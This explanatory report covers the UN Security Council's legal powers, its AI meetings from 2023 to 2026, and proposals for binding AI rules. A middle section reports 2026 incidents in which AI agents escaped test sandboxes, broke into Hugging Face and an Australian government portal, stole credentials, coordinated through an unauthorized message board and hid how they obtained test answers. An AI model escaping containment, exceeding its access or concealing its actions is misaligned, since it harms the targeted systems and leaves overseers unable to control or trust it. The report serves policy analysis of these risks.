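# The UN Security Council and other international bodies as venues for governing AI risk

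## What the Security Council and other international bodies can do

International AI governance covers the rules states agree on for AI, the ways of checking compliance, and the response when an AI system causes harm across a border. No single body is in charge of it. Suppose a company trains a model in one country, and a criminal group in a second country uses it to take down a hospital network in a third. The first country's government can regulate the company, and police in the second can arrest the group's members. The third country's government has no authority over either, so it has to ask for help, retaliate, or take the matter to an international body.

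The best international venue for governing AI risk is in dispute. The candidates include the United Nations Security Council, the UN General Assembly, a new agency with inspectors, groups of like-minded states, and direct talks between the United States and China. They differ in who takes part, how they make decisions, and whom those decisions bind.

### The risks at issue

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by an independent group that follows the Council's work, collects states' warnings about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, mass disinformation, and a fall in the expertise needed to develop a biological weapon. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human instructions and people cannot reliably stop or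 correct them. UN advisers have raised it in connection with hypothetical systems that surpass human abilities, including systems whose actions nobody could trace to a person, a company or a state. Armed forces are already putting AI into targeting, decision support and weapons, and the worry is that humans will lose meaningful control over the use of force. A governing body would need to handle these risks differently. Preventing misuse largely means policing people and companies, limiting military use requires restraint by governments, and protection against loss of control would probably need rules, in place before any harm has occurred, on how companies develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

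### How the Security Council works

Under Article 23 of the UN Charter, the Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and a departing member cannot stand again immediately. The presidency passes to a different member each month, and the United Kingdom used its turn in July 2023 to convene the Council's first meeting on AI, as UN News reported. AI has no standing place on the agenda and no regular reporting cycle, so the Council takes it up when a member pushes for it, as Security Council Report points out.

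In Article 24 of the UN Charter, member states give the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. A state that joins the UN therefore consents in advance to duties the Council may impose later. No other UN body can impose such duties on security matters.

Under Article 27 of the Charter, each Council member has one vote, and any decision needs nine votes in favour. Except on procedural matters, those nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which is the source of the veto, though the word does not appear in the Charter. In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, but its negative vote does. A resolution can therefore fail with fourteen votes in favour if a permanent member opposes it, yet pass with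 six elected members opposed. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. The Charter imposes no such duty under Chapter VII, which covers enforcement, so a permanent member could veto measures against its own AI companies.

The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, which need the votes of any nine members under Article 27 of the UN Charter. A single permanent member therefore cannot stop the Council from meeting to discuss AI, though it can stop the Council from acting. It is less clear whether nine members could also set up an AI committee over a permanent member's objection. The Charter lists the creation of subsidiary bodies under the heading "Procedure", which might suggest that they could. However, *Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 paper on the Council and AI from the NYU Center on International Cooperation,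 argues that a dedicated body would politically require more agreement among the permanent members than exists.

Before taking enforcement measures, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting economic relations or "other means of communication". The list of measures is open-ended and on its face would cover an order to all states to stop selling chips to a particular project or to disconnect a data centre, though this is an inference from the text. If such measures would be inadequate, or have proved so, Article 42 allows action "by air, sea, or land forces". Security Council Report notes a disagreement over whether that phrase also permits forcible action by cyber means. In either case, the Council relies on member states to carry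 out its decisions because it has no army or technicians of its own.

Article 34 of the UN Charter allows the Council to investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction. In *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, the international lawyer Talita de Souza Dias (2021) interprets this power as broad but tied to specific events. On her reading, a particular ransomware attack or series of attacks would qualify, but ransomware as a general problem probably would not. If the same reading holds for AI, the Council could investigate an AI incident (an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, or comes close to it) but would struggle to use Article 34 for routine inspection of laboratories.

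### What the Council can issue

Most Council meetings on AI have produced no collective text. At a briefing, experts and governments speak, and then the meeting closes. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the Council's AI meetings of July 2023, December 2024 and April 2025 and marks each "No voting". Some members may also publish their own statement, as Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece did on AI in December 2025, but it commits only the states that sign it.

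A press statement is the least formal text issued on behalf of the whole Council. According to the United Nations' *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council*, the president reads it to the press once the members reach consensus, meaning that none objects. A presidential statement also needs consensus, but the president reads it at a formal meeting and it becomes an official document. CFR Education, the teaching arm of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a presidential statement as an option when members cannot agree on a resolution.

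Council statements require consensus rather than a vote, so any of the fifteen members can hold one up, whereas only the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Security Council Report's *May 2012 Monthly Forecast* (2012) mentions a press statement on Sudan and South Sudan that took more than six months to approve. It also describes how drafters sometimes ask first for a more formal statement, then settle for a press statement to keep the substance.

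The Security Council votes on resolutions under Article 27 of the UN Charter. In many resolutions it only recommends, urges or requests action, which states may decline. Under Chapter VII, the Council can bind states by finding that Article 39 applies and then "deciding" that they shall do something, which Article 25 obliges them to carry out. A binding Chapter VII resolution is the strongest instrument in the UN system, and the only one discussed here that is backed by sanctions or force.

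That ranking describes practice better than it describes law. *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*, a companion page to a handbook on Council procedure, argues that format creates no legal hierarchy and that a decision's content determines whether it is binding. The Charter's wording supports this, since Articles 25 and 27 refer only to "decisions", not to resolutions or statements. To tell whether a future Council text on AI creates duties, a reader should therefore look at its verbs before its title. Still, a government that will not accept a binding duty in a resolution has little reason to accept the same duty in a statement, which it could block just as easily.

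### Whether AI could be a "threat to the peace"

The Security Council could impose sanctions or authorize force over AI only after making a finding under Article 39, such as that there is a threat to the peace. The Charter does not define such a threat, and the Council decides case by case. de Souza Dias finds general agreement that the Council has wide discretion, within limits set by the Charter's text, and that it has used the label broadly. Her examples include terrorism, piracy, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, drug trafficking, food crises and epidemics. In 2014 the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. Security Council Report describes such findings as political more than strictly legal, and notes that lawyers widely read the Charter as neutral about technology, meaning that it is concerned with the effect of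 an act, whatever the means.

On this record, the Council could act on an AI system even if a private company built it. Terrorists and pirates are private actors too, and Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges states to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction out of private hands. The Council could also act on harm done through computers. De Souza Dias gives the NotPetya attack of 2017 as an example of a possible threat to the peace. It hit Ukraine's main airport and state banks, and it shut down automatic sensors at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, where staff had to monitor radiation by hand. Her study is about cyber operations, so applying it to AI is an inference, but the Council would have the same grounds to act if an AI system did what NotPetya did.

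The objections are stronger when no harm has yet occurred. In de Souza Dias's account, the Council's practice has required at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violence or material harm, and a "threat" implies imminent danger. A company training a model that some scientists consider dangerous has not yet hurt anyone, and scientists disagree about whether it ever would. The health precedents are also weaker than they first appear. The Ebola outbreak was already under way when the Council acted. On HIV, the Council said in 2000 only that the epidemic "may pose a risk to stability and security". On COVID-19 in 2020, it used the phrase "likely to endanger", which echoes the Charter's language on disputes and stops short of the Article 39 formula.

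Another objection is based on sovereignty. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and how a government licenses its own software firms looks like such a matter. But the same paragraph exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so the objection loses its legal force once the Council has made an Article 39 finding and ordered enforcement. Sovereignty can still give members a reason to refuse the finding, and several of them think along these lines. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies at the Council's September 2025 debate. Russia has questioned how AI as a general theme relates to the Council's mandate.

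A paper from the NYU Center on International Cooperation points out that the Council's founders designed it for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, whereas AI involves private companies and systems whose workings outsiders can barely observe. The paper calls the implications of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped". Strictly, the Council can find a threat to the peace under that article without attributing it to anyone, as it did with Ebola. Attribution matters at the next step, when the Council has to decide whom to sanction or which government to instruct.

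Whether the Security Council could find that an AI risk is a threat to the peace under the UN Charter depends on the case. An AI-enabled attack that caused serious physical damage across borders would easily qualify. Misuse of AI to build a biological weapon would be close to the Council's existing findings on weapons proliferation. A finding that frontier AI development is itself a threat, because of possible loss of control, would be new. Supporters could argue that the Council has treated the spread of weapons as a threat before anyone used them, and that the Charter does not forbid the same reasoning here. They would also need nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which would be much harder than making the legal case.

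### The other venues

| Venue | Who belongs | How it decides | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Nine votes and no veto; any nine votes on procedure | Its decisions, on all UN members |
| General Assembly and its committees | All 193 UN members | One vote each; two-thirds on important questions, a majority on others | Budget shares; on AI policy it recommends |
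| Treaty conference | The states that take part | Its own rules, often consensus | The treaty, on states that ratify it |
| Specialised agency | States that join its founding agreement | As the founding agreement provides | As the founding agreement provides |
| Coalition forum (G7, G20, AI summits) | States that the members or the host choose | Agreement among participants | Usually nothing in law |
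| Two-party talks | Two governments | Both must agree | A treaty, if they conclude one |

The General Assembly can discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, and no state has a veto there. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, as *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* records. Russia voted against the resolution but could not block it. However, the resolution is not legally binding on anyone. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes the Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, from March 2024, as non-binding too. The Charter also gives the Security Council precedence over the Assembly. The Assembly must refer any security question that requires action to the Council, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Council is handling unless the Council asks.

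The Assembly can create subsidiary bodies without anyone's permission, and it controls the UN budget, to which members must contribute. In August 2025 it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all states. Neither can order a state to do anything. The Assembly's committees and working groups do much of the detailed work on security. On cyber security, they have produced eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour and a directory of contact points for emergencies. According to Security Council Report, 121 states had named a contact by January 2026.

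A treaty conference can produce binding law, but only for the states that join. States first negotiate a text, and each then decides whether to join. For example, states finished the text of the UN Convention against Cybercrime in 2024, and 72 of them signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, with ratification still to follow. If a conference works by consensus, one objector can hold up the text for everyone. Voting allows the majority to adopt a treaty without the objectors, but that helps little if the objectors are the states where companies build frontier AI.

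Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, are permanent organisations with their own staff and technical knowledge. Under Article 57 of the Charter, states create them by separate agreement and then bring them into relationship with the UN. The UN can start negotiations for a new agency, but it cannot create one by vote and give it powers over states that have not joined. Article 57 describes the agencies' fields as economic, social, cultural, educational, health "and related", and does not mention security. An agency that sets technical standards for AI fits that description easily. An agency that sends inspectors into data centres would need its founding states to grant it the right of entry, and would probably need some link to the Security Council for cases in which a state refuses.

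Coalition forums choose their participants, so they can leave out reluctant states. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) describes the main series of AI summits, which produced the Bletchley Declaration in Britain in November 2023, the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, and a joint statement in Paris in February 2025. These are political commitments, so a government that ignores one may face embarrassment, but other states cannot legally require it to comply. A smaller group could turn its promises into a treaty or matching national laws, and outsiders would have no vote on the contents.

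Talks between two governments are the smallest possible venue. The UN Charter lists negotiation first among the ways to settle a dispute, and two governments can keep their exchanges secret, which suits a subject as close to military secrets as AI. Everyone else has to live with the outcome, even if the talks produce no agreement. The United States and China also have less choice of venue than it seems, because each holds a veto in the Security Council. The Council will not pass a binding rule on AI that either of them is determined to refuse in private talks.

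## What the Security Council has done on AI, 2023 to 2026

The Security Council held formal meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026, and in November 2026 it debated new technology and conflict more broadly. Speakers at these meetings have asked for a Council working group, common safety tests, a reporting system for AI incidents and rules for AI in war. As of early December 2026, the Council appears to have adopted none of these proposals, nor any resolution or presidential statement specifically on AI.

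### The meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI, its 9381st meeting overall, on 18 July 2023, with Foreign Secretary James Cleverly as chair. He asked members to consider how AI would change the Council's own work, from disinformation in conflicts to the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction by states and armed groups. The briefers were Secretary-General António Guterres, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Clark told members that there were no agreed standards for testing whether a model was safe or open to misuse, and that governments could not leave the technology to companies. Yi Zeng said that AI carried a risk of human extinction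 in both the near and the long term, and proposed that the Council consider a working group on AI.

Several members wanted rules. The United Arab Emirates asked for them "before it is too late", and Mozambique called for an agreement between governments to govern and monitor AI. The Council issued no text. The most concrete announcement came from Cleverly, who said Britain would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. This became the Bletchley summit, so the first practical step came from a coalition forum outside the UN. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that Albania and the United Arab Emirates also hosted a session on AI and hate speech in December 2023. They used the "Arria formula", an informal format that lets members hear outside speakers without a formal Council meeting.

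The United States convened the Council's 9821st meeting on 19 December 2024, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair. Blinken argued that "rules of the road" could limit the dangers of AI, including more destructive cyberattacks, surveillance of dissidents, and weapons that malfunction and start a conflict. The experts disagreed about how worried to be, according to a United Nations transcript. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, and he predicted that superintelligent systems would "remain under our control". He asked governments not to hinder open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University proposed a multilateral research institute and more public investment.

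Guterres, who also briefed the Council, urged states to set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue quickly. The General Assembly created both eight months later. The Council probably deserves little credit for this, because states had already promised the two bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

South Korea convened the Security Council's 10005th meeting, an open debate on AI, on 24 September 2025. States outside the Council may also speak in an open debate. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the meeting as the signature event of South Korea's presidency. President Lee Jae Myung chaired it. In remarks that the Stimson Center quotes, he recalled that the UN's central concern at its founding was how to manage nuclear weapons. He compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow into a predator or a beloved companion.

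The briefers were Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yejin Choi of Stanford. Bengio said AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions. Choi was more concerned about access. A handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and she wanted smaller systems that need less data. Algeria's foreign minister also complained of unequal access, saying Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity. Poland, which did not have a seat on the Council, said the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and could enforce them.

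None of this led to a Council text either, and the American position had moved in the opposite direction. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records the US representative calling "so-called 'existential risks'" one of several ideological fixations that endanger progress. Nine months earlier, under a different president, the United States had promoted common rules while chairing the Council.

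### The joint statement of December 2025

On 31 December 2025, the last day of Slovenia's two-year term on the Council, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued their joint statement on AI and international peace and security. Pytlak writes in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* that the timing was no accident, and points to technology's growing role in conflicts from Ukraine to Gaza.

All four signatories belong to the European Union, and only France is a permanent member of the Council. The other eleven Council members did not sign. This does not show that they refused, but the text falls far short of the consensus that a presidential statement requires.

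### The incidents before the September 2026 meeting

In the first three meetings, speakers treated loss of control mainly as a future possibility. By September 2026, they had actual cases to discuss. Most involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers test these agents in sandboxes, environments that are supposed to be cut off from the outside world.

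In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed the incident and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investigators first thought the agents were after the answers to a difficult test. They later found that the agents had obtained the answers within hours and then worked to hide how they got them, according to Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?*. Agents had also hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the platform for weaknesses as early as May, and in one case they stole a user's credentials to reach a file related to biology.

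The UN's Scientific Panel examined the breach shortly before the Council met. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts the panel's description of how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, an Arabic-language newspaper report on the meeting, the panel concluded that the episode offers no assurance that people can reliably keep such agents under control.

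Stanciuc notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

The Australian case became public on the day of the Council meeting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government website in June and accessed public and non-public files, as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* identifies the site as a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. France had called the meeting before Albanese spoke, but his disclosure gave the Council a clear cross-border example. The developer was in one country and the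 affected government in another, and about three months passed between the intrusion and the public announcement.

The 2026 incidents were unauthorized intrusions that nobody had ordered, some of them into systems abroad. But the published accounts describe no deaths, and no disruption to public services on the scale of the 2017 NotPetya attack. If the Council's practice requires a link to violence or material harm, as de Souza Dias argues, the incidents would be weak grounds for declaring a threat to the peace. They are better evidence of what might follow. In an essay published that month, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Nobody can yet check that forecast.

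### France's case for bringing AI to the Council

France held the Council presidency in September 2026 and convened the meeting on the 23rd, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired it. Stanciuc and the Center on International Cooperation describe it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Earlier sessions had covered hate speech, peacekeeping, development and autonomous weapons, while this one was about what the Council should do about frontier models that might help attackers or escape human control.

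France argued that AI is the Council's business because it spreads "dual-use" expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Work that once required years of training or a state laboratory might soon require only a capable model. The Council already deals with the spread of biological and chemical weapons to private groups, as in Resolution 1540, and on France's reasoning that task includes technology that makes such weapons easier to build.

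This argument is shrewd because it extends a subject members already accept and doesn't require a new theory of what threatens peace. However, it fits misuse much better than loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face against instructions while OpenAI was testing them, and the dual-use argument barely applies to an attack that nobody ordered. If the Council accepted France's reasoning in full, it could justify rules against AI-assisted weapons but would still lack an agreed basis for rules on how companies train and test their models. France would need a second argument for those rules, perhaps that an agent which can break into foreign government systems endangers other states whether or not anyone ordered it to.

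Barrot said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global system of governance. He also compared the present to the start of the atomic age, when governments had to regulate a technology to gain its benefits and avoid its worst uses.

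### What the briefers proposed

Four people briefed the Council: Bengio, by then co-chair of the Scientific Panel; Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Amodei; and Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face. Before the meeting, a French official quoted in The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) gave the speaking order and said Amodei and Delangue would join remotely.

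No Chinese company spoke. 尚 and 谭 list only these four invited speakers, three of whom head American companies. It is unclear whether France approached any Chinese developer. Their absence matters because rules on frontier AI would also have to cover Chinese companies, and the Council did not hear from them which tests or reporting duties they could accept. In 2023 Britain had at least invited a scientist from a Chinese state institution.

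Bengio spoke first. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, the published text of his address, says that the agents took actions that would be crimes if a person committed them, and that the companies admit catastrophic risks yet "offer no convincing technical solutions". He acknowledged a common suspicion that the warnings are marketing, and answered that the behaviour is well documented and that independent experts have confirmed it. He called the dangers "real and imminent". The word "imminent" has some significance in the Council, since lawyers associate a threat to the peace with imminent danger. Stanciuc reports that he called for frontier AI licensing, which would normally require a developer to get official permission before building or releasing a model. This is much stricter than the voluntary commitments most companies now work under.

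Bengio's sharpest point was that the race between companies results from their own choices and that they could slow down. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, answering developers' frequent claim that they would like to slow down but cannot, because a less careful rival would take the lead.

Altman's speech gives Bengio some support. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had previously slowed development on its own because of safety concerns, so a company evidently can do it, at least for a while. That doesn't settle whether one company's restraint makes the world safer if the others carry on. Bengio's reply is stronger against the companies as a group, since together they could stop racing tomorrow, than against any single company. A company with foreign competitors could say that even a national agreement would not be enough. An international body might be useful here because it could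 give each developer some assurance about the rest.

Altman named two ways AI could go badly wrong. People could lose control of the future to AI, or a person, company or country could use the strongest models to impose its will on everyone else. He asked for common standards on capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting. He argued that governments accountable to their people should shape these standards through democratic processes, rather than leave the most important decisions to "labs in San Francisco alone". The Security Council fits that condition poorly because two of its permanent members, China and Russia, do not choose their governments through competitive elections. Read strictly, the condition suggests that a group of democracies should write the standards, though Altman presented it as a case for international cooperation.

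According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Amodei asked for an agreement banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common model-testing standards backed by better evaluation and verification, and an international mechanism for reporting serious safety incidents. A 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, so the first proposal would be new in its focus on AI systems and the people who use them. He told members that misuse and loss of control were serious enough to concern the Council as well as ministries of economy or technology. He said that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but that the risks were too large for any one company to manage.

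Both executives therefore wanted incident reporting, but events that summer showed why it would be difficult to design. Governments would have to decide whether a developer must report an agent that escapes its sandbox but is caught before it reaches anyone else, and to whom. It is also unclear whether Australia would have been entitled to hear in June about an intrusion into its own portal. Governments would need a shared definition of an AI incident to compare reports or tell whether a company was hiding something. They would also have to decide how to handle the reports, since details of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat it.

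Delangue spoke for Hugging Face, the company that the agents attacked, and he drew a different lesson from the attack. He wanted more transparency across the industry. He also argued that powerful AI was less dangerous than unequal access to it, whether between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, or strong states and weak ones. He said that AI had carried out the attack, but that it mattered more that AI had also helped his company defend itself. The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model for this because comparable American tools came with more restrictions. Delangue also warned that press coverage of another incident had needlessly alarmed the public by describing software as if it were human.

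The Chinese model is the best evidence in his case for open access, since safety restrictions on the American tools hindered the victim of an attack. But a less restricted model would be just as useful to an attacker, and a defender cannot always repair the damage in time, particularly in biology, where there is no equivalent of a software patch for someone already infected. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in sharing models, much as OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit from standards that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. These interests don't prove any speaker wrong, but they are a reason for the Council to hear from people who do not sell AI. Bengio was the only such briefer that day.

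### How governments responded, and what followed

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said technology leaders had rightly made clear that preventing disasters could not be left to them. He wanted companies to be transparent and governments to be better prepared for AI accidents. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI but said that each state should set its own controls, and that any international dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. The United States rejected global governance, while China called for stronger rules and cross-border cooperation.

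RMF24 reports that the meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of AI development. The Council did not take up the reporting mechanism that Altman and Amodei had requested, though it could have asked the Scientific Panel or the Secretary-General for advice on one without creating any binding duty.

The Council also dealt with AI in less visible ways that month. On 2 September members held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. On 11 September they were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism, their first in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes the talks as reportedly tense over references to particular groups and new language on technology. Terrorism has been an accepted part of the Council's work since at least 2001, so if members struggled to agree on the technology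 wording in that statement, a statement devoted to AI would be harder to agree on.

Latvia convened the next large meeting, an open debate on 24 November 2026, as ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports. It was titled "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change" and was about whether conflict resolution could keep pace as AI and drones reshape war, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Guterres briefed the Council on three risks, which Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* lists: military use, disinformation, and an uncontrolled race driven by profit and rivalry between states. He repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned that AI systems that advise commanders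 could generate large numbers of targeting decisions that violate the laws of war, as SANA's *الأمم المتحدة تدعو إلى توظيف الذكاء الاصطناعي وحظر الروبوتات القاتلة* reports.

Most of this concerned the battlefield, so the debate was closer to the meetings of 2024 and 2025 than to the one in September. Guterres returned to AI safety in one passage. He asked for common basic standards, agreed methods of assessing risk, and eventually a multilateral framework for managing AI risk under independent oversight, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc*. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the manufacturers responsible. He pointed to the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, and did not ask the Council to impose such a framework itself. News reports of the debate describe speeches and mention no adopted text.

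### Whether the meetings are only talk

The critics have a good deal of evidence. Jack Clark told the Council in 2023 that the world lacked standards for testing AI models, and in 2026 the chief executive of Clark's company was still asking it for common testing standards. The working group that Yi Zeng proposed does not exist. The NYU Center on International Cooperation finds that the Council still has no structured access to technical expertise on AI and no systematic way to draw on the bodies that the General Assembly has created. Bengio's appearance in September does not change this, because France invited him and the next president was free to invite nobody. The Stimson Center says that the technology evolves faster than diplomats can reach consensus. Seventeen months passed between the first and second formal meetings, and nine months between the second and third.

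The NYU Center on International Cooperation also gives the most ambitious defence of the meetings, arguing that Council debates can help form customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe the law requires it. When governments repeat a phrase such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, in General Assembly resolutions and in UN reports, the phrase becomes harder to reject and may later appear in a treaty. Brazil used that phrase in the Council in July 2023, and Portugal's president made a similar demand about the use of force in September 2025.

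The claim that a custom is forming has some merit for military AI, where many states have converged on similar language. It is much less convincing for frontier AI. States have not given comparable support to any phrase about training or testing models, and customary law depends on what states do as well as what they say. The country with the leading AI companies also keeps saying that it rejects global governance, which makes the claim harder to defend.

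A more modest defence of the meetings is that they determine what governments pay attention to. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. The Council's meetings explain only a little of this increase, because ChatGPT was released in between and the incidents of 2026 would have attracted attention wherever diplomats discussed them.

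The Council's influence is easier to see in what particular speakers have said on the record. Amodei has promised before fifteen governments that Anthropic will slow down as much as necessary, and any of them can quote that back to him. France, a permanent member, has put forward a legal rationale that the drafters of a future resolution could use. Members used to ask whether AI matters to peace, and they now ask what should happen when an AI agent breaks into another country's systems. A meeting takes little effort and no permanent member can veto it, so it is a sensible interim step for states that want rules but cannot get them past the veto, provided they do not mistake it for progress on the rules.

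The NYU Center on International Cooperation suggests three small next steps that it considers realistic: regular briefings on AI, attention to AI in the Council's work on individual countries, and more use of the expert groups that already monitor violations for the Council. It expects permanent members to resist limits on the military AI they are developing, and thinks the use of AI to support mediation and peacekeeping will be easier to begin with.

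## The case for binding rules from the Security Council itself

Supporters of using the Security Council to govern AI start from the fact that it is the only body that can place a legal duty on every government at once. A terrorist group or a reckless developer needs only one country with weak laws. A treaty would leave such gaps and could take years to ratify. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. The Council agreed on Resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction out of private hands, in seven months, and the resolution bound all 191 UN members as soon as it passed. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) pointed out that such resolutions make law much faster than treaty negotiations do.

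Speed and reach arguably matter more for AI than for nuclear equipment. A thief can copy a stolen model to another continent in hours, with no physical shipment to inspect. A developer that dislikes the rules in one country can rent computing power in another. The Council can bind the country where the copy ends up, which a coalition of careful governments cannot do.

### Who has proposed it for AI

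Few officials have asked outright for binding AI rules from the Security Council. The clearest proposal came from Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, at the Council's debate in September 2025. Moho Amer (2025) reports in *Nasser Bourita Calls for the Responsible Use of AI* that he urged the UN to consider a framework inspired by Resolution 1540. Security Council Report describes the proposal as covering AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors, so it would not cover AI companies' ordinary business.

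Others have come close to calling for binding Council rules on AI. The UAE Mission to the UN has warned that non-state actors could misuse AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and linked the danger to Resolution 1540. *New technologies and AI* (Punzi, 2024) considers how that resolution might develop in response to AI. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons would suit a Council resolution, though he asked only for an agreement. In 2023 the American diplomat Jeffrey DeLaurentis told members that the Council "already has experience addressing dual-use capabilities", according to PYMNTS's *UN Security Council Wants to ‘Exercise Leadership’ in Regulating AI*. The US government has since turned against global governance of AI.

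Guterres is a less certain supporter of binding Council rules than his speeches suggest. He told the Council in December 2024 that every delay in setting international guardrails increased the risk for everyone (UN Geneva, 2024), but that is not a request for a Chapter VII resolution. In 2023 he had favoured a separate UN watchdog. Deccan Herald's *UN officials urge regulation of artificial intelligence* described a legally binding resolution as a distant prospect that year, and no member appears to have published a draft since.

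### Resolution 1373 and terrorist financing

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It ordered all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze the assets of terrorists and their supporters, deny them safe haven and tighten border controls. A treaty against terrorist financing already existed, but it had not taken effect because too few states had ratified it. With a single vote, the Council made much of the treaty's content binding on all states.

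Resolution 1373 used the Council's powers in a new way by creating general duties with no end date. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, Ahlström's legal study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that the Council had previously used Chapter VII mainly against a more or less specific threat in a particular situation.

The Council set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee of all fifteen members and gave states 90 days to report on their laws. By the end of 2001, 112 states had reported. The committee later gained a permanent staff of experts, who visit countries with their governments' consent and identify gaps in their laws. It works by persuasion, and Ahlström describes it as conciliatory and non-confrontational.

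The resolution did not define terrorism, so each government could apply the new duties to anyone it classed as a terrorist under its own law. An AI resolution that banned "dangerous" systems without defining them would give governments the same freedom, including those that want a pretext to shut down software their critics use.

### Resolution 1540 and weapons of mass destruction

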